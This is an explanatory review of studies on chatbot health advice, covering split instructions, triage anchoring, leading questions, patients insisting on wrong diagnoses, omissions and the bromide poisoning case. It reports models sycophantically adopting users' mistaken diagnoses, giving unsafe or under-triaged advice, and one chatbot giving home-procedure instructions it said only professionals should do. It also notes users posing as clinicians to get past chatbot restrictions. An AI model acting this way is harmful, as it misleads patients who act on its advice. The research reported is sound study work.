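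One likely cause is that the model answers early. In the programming and arithmetic tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer during the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when the first attempt came in the last fifth. Some of this gap may arise because certain problems that invite an early attempt are also harder, but early attempts could plausibly lower scores themselves, because the model's earlier guesses are part of the text it works from. Later answers also grew longer, as if the models were adding to the first attempt instead of starting again. Models may make the least use of facts given in the middle of a conversation. When they summarised documents that arrived over eight turns, 20 per cent of the citations in the last summary were to documents from the eighth turn, and only 8 per cent were to those from the second or third.

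Repeating the facts helps. When the simulated user restated everything in one last message, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored when given the complete instruction at the start. The researchers advise people to ask the chatbot to consolidate what they have told it and to paste the result into a new conversation. For the woman with the calf pain, the summary would include the flight if she had mentioned it and the model had overlooked it, but not if she had never typed it.

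Unlike real users, the simulated users always supplied every fact in the end, so the researchers think their figures understate the problem. But few people give only one fact per message, and none of the six tasks involved advice about someone's life. The effect also depends on the task. Two models translated a document as well a few sentences at a time as all at once, since a new sentence rarely changes the translation of earlier ones. Medical advice is more like the snowball problem, because a new fact can change the whole answer.

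Newer studies find the same pattern. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) repeated the test on five models, and all five did worse with split instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss ranged from 0.137 for a model named Luna to 0.224 for Qwen. The models that did best with complete instructions did not always lose the least. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) let models retrieve documents as they answered. Retrieval improved their answers, but on average the models still did worse when the question arrived in pieces.

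*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) is closer to ordinary use because it draws on 238 real threads of patients' questions. GPT-5's average score dropped from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's from 58.2 to 50.2. The later questions may be harder, so this comparison is less controlled than one that splits a single instruction. The scores suggest that a better model still gives better answers later in a conversation, but by a smaller margin. GPT-5 was 17 points ahead of GPT-4o on the first question and about 9 ahead by the third.

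### New facts that don't change the judgement

In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how models interpret an emergency department nurse's interview with a patient as it unfolds. They used 425 nurse-patient conversations that a language model wrote from hospital records and 50 that two emergency clinicians wrote. Six models assigned each patient an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 after the four opening turns, which contain the patient's main complaint, and again after a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the rest of the conversation.

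The study measures agreement with the correct level using weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so mistaking level 1 for level 5 counts 16 times as much as mistaking it for level 2. The table gives the results for the 425 conversations, alongside each model's score when it received the hospital record all at once. The last column shows how the final score changed when the researchers deleted the opening complaint.

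| Model | Whole record | After the complaint | After the whole conversation | Change without the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 4, larger | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 4, smaller | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.5, larger | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Qwen 3.5, smaller | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.06 |

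Adding the rest of the interview did not clearly help any model, and it made both Qwen models worse. Scores were higher on the clinicians' own 50 conversations, but the later turns again made no clear difference. Turning on the models' extended reasoning mostly left the results unchanged or made them worse.

The researchers attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to hold on to an initial piece of information. To test the idea, they altered the conversations. Deleting the complaint lowered agreement at the first checkpoint by about 0.03 to 0.21. Moving it to the end had the same effect until the complaint appeared, and then scores returned to about their usual level. Shuffling the turns also lowered the early scores. Deleting later stretches of the interview changed very little.

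These results support anchoring less well than the paper's title implies. If models relied most on what came first, a complaint that arrived last should have had less influence, yet it restored the score. Once the whole conversation was available, shuffling it had no clear effect on any model, and deleting the complaint made no clear difference to Claude, GPT-5.5 or the larger Gemma, possibly because they could infer it from the later turns. There is stronger evidence that the models gained almost nothing from the rest of the interview, whatever its order.

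The models noticed the details but had trouble turning them into an urgency level. Claude and GPT-5.5 picked out 3.8 red flags per conversation in the most urgent cases, compared with 1.8 in the least urgent. For the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability given to the correct level fell as the conversation went on, typically to between a half and a sixth of its earlier value. For example, it might fall from 30 per cent to 14 per cent, or to 5 per cent.

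The models' ratings clustered at levels 2 and 3, and every model under-triaged the most urgent patients at every checkpoint. Srirag and colleagues also let the models decide when they had enough information to give a rating. Most gave one a quarter or half of the way through, and on a sample of 50 conversations their agreement with the correct level was at most 0.30. The interviews evidently contained enough information for a good decision, because three emergency clinicians, who later became co-authors of the paper, waited longer and scored 0.89 or more on the same conversations.

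This suggests that a clarifying question may not be enough to help the woman at home. The model has to ask about swelling and, if she says yes, withdraw its advice about stretches. But the study covers one formal scale in emergency care, and models can clearly use new facts for other purposes, as the chatbots that interviewed participants in the Fitbit trial did for diagnosis.

### Tone, gender and typing errors

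A model can also give different advice when the same facts are worded differently. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite medical cases in four ways. Two versions swapped or removed the patient's gender, after the researchers had excluded cases where gender mattered medically. The other two made the patient sound more colourful or more uncertain. Five models and ten physicians then judged whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or referral. The researchers treated the majority view of three physicians who had read the original case as the correct answer.

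GPT-4o matched that answer in 91.7 per cent of the original cases, slightly more often than individual physicians did, at 90.5 per cent. When the patient's language became colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points and Qwen 2.5's by 16. Google's MedGemma, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy of the five on the original cases, but it never lost more than 4 points.

A rewrite might accidentally change a case's medical meaning, and with it the right answer, so the researchers looked separately at cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. In these cases, averaged over all four kinds of rewriting, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen and 14.2 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Some of GPT-4o's sensitivity to rewriting may therefore have reflected real changes in the cases, but the other two models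 still lost a lot of accuracy. All five models tested are now old.

Most of the models tended to recommend unnecessary care, and rewriting often made this worse. That seems to contradict the emergency study, where models under-triaged the sickest patients. A tendency to rate cases as moderately urgent would produce both errors, making advice too cautious for mild problems and not cautious enough for dangerous ones, though no study here tests this directly. Too little caution is the more serious error for users because it can delay treatment for a clot, while too much wastes an afternoon in a waiting room.

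Draelos and colleagues cite earlier research in which models gave worse answers to questions with typos or misspellings, and warn that people with less education may get worse advice as a result. Those people may also supply fewer facts, which would make the advice worse still.

### Systems that have to gather the facts

Tests of medical chatbots usually give the model a complete case vignette. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Johri and colleagues turned vignettes into conversations, so the model had to gather the patient's history itself. Srirag and colleagues list this study among several such tests in which performance fell, and note that researchers often attribute the drop to the model committing early to a first guess.

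The best evidence that AI need not answer at once comes from MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system built to investigate a case step by step by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that, in a study published in *Science* in October, the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47. AI can therefore choose good questions and make good use of the answers, at least when its designers build it for that purpose.

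However, MAI-DxO gets its information from a much better source than a chatbot does. In a simulated case, someone has already established and recorded the facts, so the system gets a relevant reply when it asks about recent travel and a result when it orders a scan. The woman with the calf pain might answer "no" to a question about travel because she thinks it means a trip abroad this week. She might stop replying after the second question, or say that her leg looks fine without comparing it with the other one. If her answers leave real doubt about a clot, the chatbot has to persuade her to get an ultrasound because it can't order one.

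## Which follow-up questions users ask

After the woman with calf pain gets her five stretches, her next message largely determines whether the flight and the pill ever come up. *What's Up, Doc?* describes in detail what people do at this point, based on HealthChat-11K, a set of about 11,000 real conversations containing 25,000 user messages.

### Eleven thousand conversations about health

The researchers started with LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-1M, two public collections of about a million chatbot conversations each. They dropped toxic and non-English conversations, then had Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, remove those that were sexual, fictional, academic or not about health, which left about 37,000. A second pass, with examples of what to reject, left about 16,000. They then removed about 500 more unsuitable conversations, 2,000 duplicates, and finally any conversation in which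 more than half of the user's messages were off topic.

Gemini also labelled every user message with one or more of 32 codes that the researchers had devised with two clinicians. The codes cover giving context, requesting information, managing the conversation (such as by disagreeing or saying thanks) and going off topic.

People checked samples of Gemini's work. Of the conversations it included from a test set of 300, 85 per cent also met a human expert's criteria. In another check, 84 per cent of its labels were right at the level of broad types such as "treatment inquiry". In a third, which covered ten examples of each label, at least eight were correct for every label. The checks measured how much of what Gemini kept or labelled was right, but not how much it missed. Errors of this size hardly affect the figures for common kinds of message, but they could distort those for rare ones.

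The average message is 24 tokens (words or parts of words), or somewhat under 20 English words. That is about half the length of the woman's chatty message. Fifty-five per cent of conversations have one turn (one message and one reply), 18 per cent have two, 9 per cent have three and 18 per cent have four or more.

Users request information almost four times as often as they do anything else. After one request, the next message is another request 57 per cent of the time. That figure presumably covers only conversations that continued, since only about 14,000 of the 25,000 messages were followed by another. The most common repeated requests are about treatments and lifestyle. Few users react openly to what they read, with 1.99 per cent of conversations containing disagreement or distress and 1.23 per cent containing thanks or some other sign of satisfaction.

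### Why a conversation stops

A user who sends only one message may have been satisfied, given up or gone elsewhere. Wardle and colleagues found that people moved between ChatGPT, Google and other sources when they looked into a health question, so the follow-up to a chatbot's answer may be a web search that doesn't appear in the chat log. Satisfaction also doesn't show that the answer was safe, since the woman would probably be satisfied with her stretches.

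Message counts can also be misleading. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) covers 5,635 conversations in Nepali with 27,689 user messages, or nearly five per conversation, compared with 2.3 in HealthChat-11K. But many of those messages were remarks such as "thank you" or "bye". The researchers kept 14,132 meaningful ones, or about 2.5 per conversation, which is close to the HealthChat-11K figure.

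HealthChat-11K has other limits. Some of its conversations are years old, and older models may have drawn different follow-ups than current ones would, because users ask for clarification when an answer confuses them and reply when a model asks a question. People who know their messages may become public are probably more guarded. The researchers also couldn't always tell a patient from a student, and some users pose as clinicians to get past a chatbot's restrictions.

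Microsoft has much newer and larger logs. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations from January 2026, about 45 per cent of them in English. Nearly one in five were about a particular person's symptoms or condition, and about one in seven of those were about someone other than the user, such as a child or parent. Users asking about someone else may not know the decisive facts even if the chatbot asks. The study doesn't show which follow-ups people sent, because the researchers classified each conversation as a whole, working from a short summary to protect privacy.

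### Facts that arrive late

Some users mention decisive medical history only after they have received advice. In one HealthChat-11K conversation, a patient asked how to lower a lab value, then mentioned that a clinician had already called it genetic and not something to act on. The researchers do not report how often this happens. The platelet patient in the Google study similarly mentioned hydroxyurea only after receiving advice.

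Advice can remind users of facts they left out. A patient who reads a list of ways to lower a value may well remember what the doctor said about it. But the advice has to touch on the missing fact, and a list of calf stretches wouldn't remind the woman of her flight.

In illustrative pairs of simulated conversations from *PersonaChatBench*, the same opening message led to different facts and different scores as the follow-ups diverged.

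In other cases the user has already supplied the fact, but in a different conversation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories, up to February 2026, of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They had a Gemini model rate the safety of each of the 15,555 health conversations twice, first on its own and then alongside what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations rated safe on their own were rated unsafe for that user when the model had the earlier information.

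Ratings of fitness advice changed most. It looked among the safest kinds of advice on its own but among the riskiest once the rater knew the user's conditions, because fasting or heavy lifting can harm someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery. Calf stretches could also look safe until the user's conditions are known. If the woman had asked ChatGPT about her contraceptive pill in the spring, she might reasonably assume that it still had that information. The ratings come from a model, not from clinicians, and a model that has just processed a list of someone's health problems may overestimate the danger. Even so, the study shows that asking users for more facts is only part of the solution, since some have already given them.

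### Clinicians posing as chatbots

People's follow-up questions also depend on how the other side behaves. In *Conversational AI in health*, Li, Wang and colleagues told 18 people with skin problems that they would be chatting with an AI. For ten, a dermatologist secretly wrote all the replies. The other eight got replies from Med-PaLM 2, an early Google medical model, after a dermatologist had checked the replies and edited them where necessary.

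People sent more messages to the disguised dermatologists and asked them more questions about the diagnosis, their symptoms and what to do next. In both groups, people mostly described their problem in the first half of the conversation and asked their questions in the second. The most common reason the supervising dermatologists had to edit the model's replies was that it had offered a diagnosis too early. An early diagnosis may keep users from fully describing their problem and from asking some of the questions that would have followed.

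Fewer messages did not clearly lead to worse advice, though. The supervising dermatologists judged the model's diagnosis consistent with their own in four of the eight cases, and its suggested next steps appropriate in all eight. The groups were very small, and Med-PaLM 2 was designed to answer single questions.

*Beyond the Waiting Room* (Li, Gross and colleagues, 2024) studied interviews with 33 patients waiting to see a doctor at a walk-in clinic near Toronto. GPT-4 interviewed 16 of them, and medical professionals posing as a chatbot interviewed the other 17, using the same instructions and list of questions. The professionals followed up on answers more often, and patients found those conversations more relevant and thorough. Neither GPT-4 nor the professionals gave advice, so the study can't show whether the extra questions would have made advice safer.

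### Questions that contain their own answer

A leading question, such as "Will magnesium stop my calf cramps?", already contains the answer the user expects. *What's Up, Doc?* reports that about 23 per cent of messages asking for treatment recommendations were leading questions, and that about a third of the conversations with such messages included at least one. Many of the leading questions were follow-ups to an earlier question about treatment. A language model identified the leading questions, and a person who checked 100 of its decisions agreed with 88.

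A leading question is harmless if the treatment it names is a good one, so two clinicians separately judged whether 75 of the questions concerned inappropriate treatments. One counted 26 and the other 28, but they agreed on only 18, or 24 per cent. They disagreed about another 18, which suggests many of these cases are hard to judge even with medical training. Together, the two percentages imply that about one in 18 requests for treatment advice suggested a treatment both clinicians would have rejected. Some users asked what dose to take of a supplement that was not an accepted treatment. One wanted to carry out a procedure on their child at home, and the chatbot said only professionals should do it but gave instructions anyway.

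Leading questions invite sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. They put the user's expectation into the text that the model bases its answer on. Training can strengthen the effect, because people tend to rate agreeable replies highly. But a model can also fail the woman without being sycophantic. If it truthfully tells her that magnesium probably won't do much for cramps, she still believes she has a cramp. To help her, it has to question that assumption.

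### When the user insists

In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured how often a patient's mistaken belief changes a model's diagnosis. They rewrote 1,391 medical cases in the first person and had nine models list the five most likely diagnoses for each case. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis in three successive messages without adding any symptoms, so the models had no medical reason to change their answers.

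On average, the models made the patient's belief their leading diagnosis in 23.2 per cent of conversations, and in 32.1 per cent when the belief was a plausible alternative to the right answer. In another 19.5 per cent of all conversations, they switched to a third diagnosis. The table shows four of the nine models. The first and last columns are for plausible wrong beliefs, and the last covers only cases from medical exam questions.

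| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis | Adopted an invented disease | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% | about 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% | about 12 |
| MedGemma | 48.3% | 26.2% | 17.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 79.2% | 50.0% | 31.9 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were the free models of the two most widely used chat assistants, so their results best indicate what an ordinary user would see. They rarely or never accepted a disease the researchers had made up, but each lost about 12 points of accuracy when the patient's mistake was plausible. MedGemma is a version of Gemma 3 with extra medical training, and that training evidently helped.

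When the simulated patient expressed doubt without naming a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65 per cent of conversations on average. They did so less often with three of the four kinds of patient who did name a disease. Some of the changes after expressions of doubt may have been improvements, since many of the cases were hard and the first diagnosis was often wrong.

These patients were more stubborn than most users. They objected three times in a row, while fewer than 2 per cent of the conversations in HealthChat-11K contain any disagreement or distress. They also described their symptoms in clinical language. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning.

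*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates in a gentler test. The study put 500 general medical questions to five models that anyone can download, along with a false claim. When the user was presented as a layperson, the models accepted the claim 2.0 per cent of the time if it came in the first message and 5.1 per cent if it challenged an answer that was already correct. Ping and colleagues note that an earlier study found the opposite order, so it is unsettled whether follow-ups are riskier than opening messages. Their questions had established answers and the user pushed back only once, which probably explains much of the difference from the diagnosis experiment. The woman's case is closer to the diagnosis experiment, because the model has to work out a cause from symptoms.

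Ping and colleagues also found that, across all the kinds of user they simulated, the models gave in to 8.7 per cent of unsupported challenges but only 5.7 per cent of those that cited invented guidelines. The models' written reasoning suggests that they examined the fake evidence more closely when it arrived after their first answer.

### Which follow-ups would reveal the clot

Follow-ups can do at least six different things. In the examples below, the woman has just received her stretches.

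| What the follow-up does | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a fact | "My sock feels tight on that side." | Gives the model a sign of swelling |
| Asks for more of the same | "How long should I hold each stretch?" | Keeps the conversation on cramps |
| Changes the topic | "Which running shoes should I buy?" | Leaves the calf behind |
| Seeks reassurance | "It's just a cramp, isn't it?" | Invites the model to agree |
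| Challenges | "Are you sure it's a cramp?" | Makes the model reconsider, without new facts |
| Asks what would change the advice | "What would make this more serious than a cramp?" | Brings up swelling, travel and the pill |

The second kind probably resembles much of what people send, since one request for information often follows another. It is also among the least useful here, because even a perfect answer about how long to hold a stretch wouldn't mention clots. Asking for reassurance is riskier, because her question is leading and a simple "yes" would make her less likely to see a doctor. "Could this be an emergency?" comes from the same worry but doesn't reveal which answer she hopes for.

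A challenge can help or harm, depending on what the model has just told her. If it has assumed a cramp, her doubt may lead it to mention a clot. But if it has correctly warned her about a clot and she replies, "I really think it's just a cramp," she could talk it out of the right answer. When patients held plausible alternative beliefs like this one, Claude Sonnet 5 came to agree with them in 10.7 per cent of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7 per cent.

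Asking what would change the advice avoids this problem because it doesn't push the model towards a particular answer. The woman also doesn't need to know which facts matter, because the model can list the warning signs from general knowledge and she can compare them with the state of her leg and what has happened that week. In the diagnosis experiment, a neutral question changed the leading diagnosis least often for seven of the nine models, which is mildly encouraging. But none of the 32 codes in HealthChat-11K is specific to questions about what would change the advice, so the analysis doesn't measure how often people ask them, and neither sycophancy experiment tested whether they make advice safer.

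A user can also reveal the danger by accident. If the woman changed the topic and asked, "Is it all right to fly home on Sunday?", her question would reveal that she was travelling. The model would then have to connect the journey with the calf pain it had already treated as a cramp, and ask how long the flight out had been.

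## How a well-written answer can be unsafe

Suppose that none of the woman's follow-ups brings up the flight, the pill or the swelling. The chatbot's answer might then read like this:

> Calf cramps are common in runners, and most go away without treatment. A good stretch is to stand facing a wall with the sore leg behind you, keep that heel on the floor and lean forward until you feel a gentle pull. Holding it for 20 to 30 seconds, three times on each side, is usually enough. New shoes can strain the calf, so it helps to build up your distance slowly. If the pain lasts more than a week, a doctor or physiotherapist can look for the cause.

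Every sentence in the answer is true, so someone who checked it line by line would find nothing to correct, and the advice is good for someone with a cramp. The answer is also polished, meaning fluent, organised and confident. But it doesn't warn the woman about blood clots or suggest that she compare her calves. The last sentence, about a doctor looking for the cause after a week, adds to the danger. She will probably conclude that she can wait that long, but a possible clot needs a doctor's attention the same day.

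### Six ways an answer can endanger its reader

| Kind of danger | Example | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "A clot always turns the leg red." | She sees no redness and rules out a clot |
| Missing warning | Stretches, with no word about swelling | She has no reason to check her leg |
| Wrong urgency | "If one calf is swollen, mention it at your next check-up." | She waits for weeks |
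| Accepted false premise | "Since this is a cramp, try stretching." | Her guess becomes the diagnosis |
| General advice that doesn't fit her | "Firm massage helps most sore calves." | She massages a leg that may contain a clot, which doctors advise against |
| Sound and unsound advice mixed | "Rest, drink water, and see a doctor only if the leg turns red." | The sensible parts make the bad part more believable |

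An answer can have several of these problems at once. The polished reply accepts the woman's premise, leaves out a warning and implies the wrong level of urgency. Fact-checking works best on false statements and is much less useful for catching omissions, because there is no sentence to check.

### Short questions from the public

Draelos and colleagues measured how often chatbots gave bad answers to ordinary health questions. They collected 222 questions suggested by search engines, split about equally among adult medicine, children's health and women's health. They chose questions that asked for advice about a diagnosis or treatment because people are likely to act on the answers. In late 2024, they typed each question, with no further instructions, into the public websites for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3, producing 888 answers.

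Fifteen physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. An answer was "acceptable" if it was as good as a written reply from a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty. Otherwise it was "problematic", and the physician marked the reasons. One possible reason was "unsafe", meaning that part of the answer could harm a patient if the patient or a caregiver acted on it.

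The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6 per cent for Claude to 43.2 per cent for Llama. The share of unsafe answers was 5.0 per cent for Claude, 13.1 per cent for Llama and 13.5 per cent for GPT-4o. The most common fault was failing to take a medical history, and the least common was poor writing.

One unsafe answer was factually wrong. Asked whether a mother with herpes can breastfeed, Gemini suggested bottle-feeding the baby with milk from the affected breast, which could pass on an infection that is often fatal in infants. Asked how to clear mucus from a child's throat, GPT-4o gave general advice: water, soup and herbal tea. These are fine for a five-year-old but can fatally disturb the balance of salts in a young baby's blood. The study also includes a case much like the calf cramp, in which GPT-4o explained how to relieve "pregnancy sciatica" without mentioning that back pain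 in pregnancy can be a sign of early labour.

The physicians found missing information in 18 to 22 per cent of each chatbot's answers, and recorded it separately from unsafe content. Some of those omissions could also cause harm, so counting them as unsafe would probably raise the rate of unsafe answers. However, only one physician graded each answer, and a second might have been more lenient.

The chatbots often failed on different questions. All four gave acceptable answers to 80 of the questions, and all four gave problematic answers to only nine, including "How can I stop heart palpitations?" A second chatbot might therefore correct the first one's mistake, though a user who gets conflicting answers still has to decide which to believe.

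### Harm from what is missing

NOHARM, a benchmark for medical advice, counts omissions directly. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, *First, do NOHARM*) built it from 100 real cases, across ten specialties, in which a primary care doctor at Stanford had written to a specialist for advice. The researchers changed details to protect patients' identities. They also made ten variants of each case by changing things that should not affect the advice, such as an irrelevant past illness.

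The researchers listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take across the cases, from ordering a blood test to sending the patient to an emergency department. A panel of 29 board-certified physicians, 23 of them specialists, rated the actions from 1 to 9, with three physicians rating each one. A 1 meant that taking the action could cause severe harm, and a 9 meant that omitting it could. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it that way. A language model then compared each AI system's advice with the list, and its results matched physicians' judgments about as well as physicians' judgments matched one another.

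The latest version, from 2026, focuses on 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the severe errors.

For comparison, doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37 per cent of the cases. The worst system therefore cut that risk by only about a third, while the best cut it by more than nine-tenths.

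The omission figures may be somewhat high, for two reasons. The grading program was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the missing items were also advice to the patient or plans for follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might add without prompting. But a patient at home can't fill those gaps. The sentence the woman most needs, "Come back if the leg swells," is follow-up advice.

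Physicians leave things out too. In a randomised part of the study, 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for the same cases. They scored higher with AI than without it, but still lower than the leading models alone.

How much a model leaves out can also depend on the subject. *IatroBench* (2026), another test of omissions in medical answers, scores the harm from these omissions on a scale of 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several of the emergency scenarios but 4 in one about reducing the harm from a risky activity, where no other model scored above 2.

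### The wrong urgency, and a different answer next time

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer chatbots on 150 questions about breathing and the lungs. The researchers took 100 questions from public patient enquiries and wrote the other 50. A third of the 150 were low-risk, a third called for a medical assessment within three days, and a third described emergencies. In July 2026 they put each question to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 twice, in separate conversations several days apart.

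Two respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled important disagreements. They judged accuracy and safety separately, so an answer with a correct explanation could still fail if it sent the patient to the wrong place or at the wrong time. A general disclaimer did not make up for unsafe advice. A "major safety error" was an error that could reasonably change what a patient did and raise the risk of serious harm. The first five rows below come from the first round of answers, and the last two compare the rounds.

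| Result | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Under-triage, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, emergencies | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Over-triage, all questions | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Same clinical advice both times | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |
| Contradictory advice | 0.7% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

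All three models did worst on emergencies, where mistakes matter most. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 50 emergencies, and ChatGPT-5.5's 8 per cent is four answers. But each model gave some answers saying that a person with an emergency could wait.

In the repeat test, ChatGPT-5.5 contradicted itself or changed its advice in a way that mattered on nine of the 150 questions, an inconsistency that a single score can't show. Unannounced model updates between the two rounds may explain some of these changes. Consistent advice can also be unsafe, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

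Good writing was not a reliable sign of safety either. Grok's typical answer scored 4 out of 5 for clarity, but one in ten of its answers contained a major safety error. Its answers were also the shortest and, by the standard readability formulas, the easiest to read. Clarity and safety did go together across the three models, with ChatGPT-5.5 scoring highest for clarity and making the fewest safety errors.

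The test was easier than real life in one way, because the researchers discarded 12 candidate questions that contained too little clinical information. They might well have discarded the woman's request for stretches for the same reason. But the test was also harder, because a model that asked for more details never received a reply.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

The best-known case of harm involves a statement that may have been true in a different context. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

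As he improved, he explained that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and had decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide he bought online. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

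The doctors established that he had been poisoned, but they couldn't establish what ChatGPT had told him because they never saw the conversation. He said he had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, and the doctors thought this was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They don't know how he worded his question, whether he mentioned food, or whether the chatbot gave a warning that he ignored.

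They therefore asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride. Its answer included bromide and noted that context matters, but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This makes the patient's account plausible without confirming it. It also shows how general advice can fail, because bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses but not in food.

OpenAI said in 2025 that its safety teams were working to reduce such risks and to train its products to encourage people to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an informal test that put the man's question and five common health questions to four chatbots. None of the chatbots repeated the bromide mistake, though Illingworth found that their answers still left things out. Newer models may simply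 have learned about this particular error, because the case has had so much publicity.

### Wrong dates for voters

People can also lose something important through a wrong answer outside medicine. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search services. The researchers worded their questions using Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect real searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9 per cent of October's answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9 per cent, the error could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline or skip a required step.

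On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The chatbots failed to answer 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish, but only 14 per cent of the same questions in English. Failing to answer is less dangerous than giving a wrong date, because voters who get no answer know to look elsewhere.

NPR covered the findings in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), one example was that Claude gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A wrong deadline looks just as convincing as the right one, though a voter can check it on an official website in a minute.

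Anthropic replied that the researchers had run part of the test through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared both ways of accessing Claude and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent ordinary use. That objection seems to fit a separate test better, in which NPR pressed five chatbots to name candidates to vote for.

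### Why the rates differ

| Study | Questions | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draelos and colleagues | Common health searches | Content that could harm someone who acted on it | 5.0–13.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Cases that doctors referred to specialists | An error that three physicians all rated as potentially severe | 2.9–24.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Lung questions, one third of them emergencies | An error likely to change behaviour and raise the risk of serious harm | 3.3–10.0% |
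| Gardner | Common searches about voting | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

Nobody in these studies acted on the answers, so none of these figures measures how often chatbots harm people. The figures also can't be ranked against one another, because the tests differ in at least three ways.

The first is how hard the questions are. ChatGPT-5.5 failed to give a clinically acceptable answer to 4 per cent of low-risk lung questions, 10 per cent of moderate-risk ones and 22 per cent of emergencies. With equal numbers of each, the overall failure rate is 12 per cent. Suppose instead that of every 100 real questions, 90 are low-risk, 8 moderate and 2 emergencies. The rate would then be

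0.90 × 4 + 0.08 × 10 + 0.02 × 22 ≈ 4.8 per cent.

The model and its answers to each kind of question are the same. The lower figure describes the average user better, but it would not reassure the two people with emergencies.

The definition of failure matters just as much. Among ChatGPT-5.5's answers, 12 per cent were unacceptable, but only 3.3 per cent contained a major safety error. Results for election answers also vary with the definition. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29 per cent of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but only 12 per cent could meaningfully mislead voters. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections in a Forum AI study contained a factual error.

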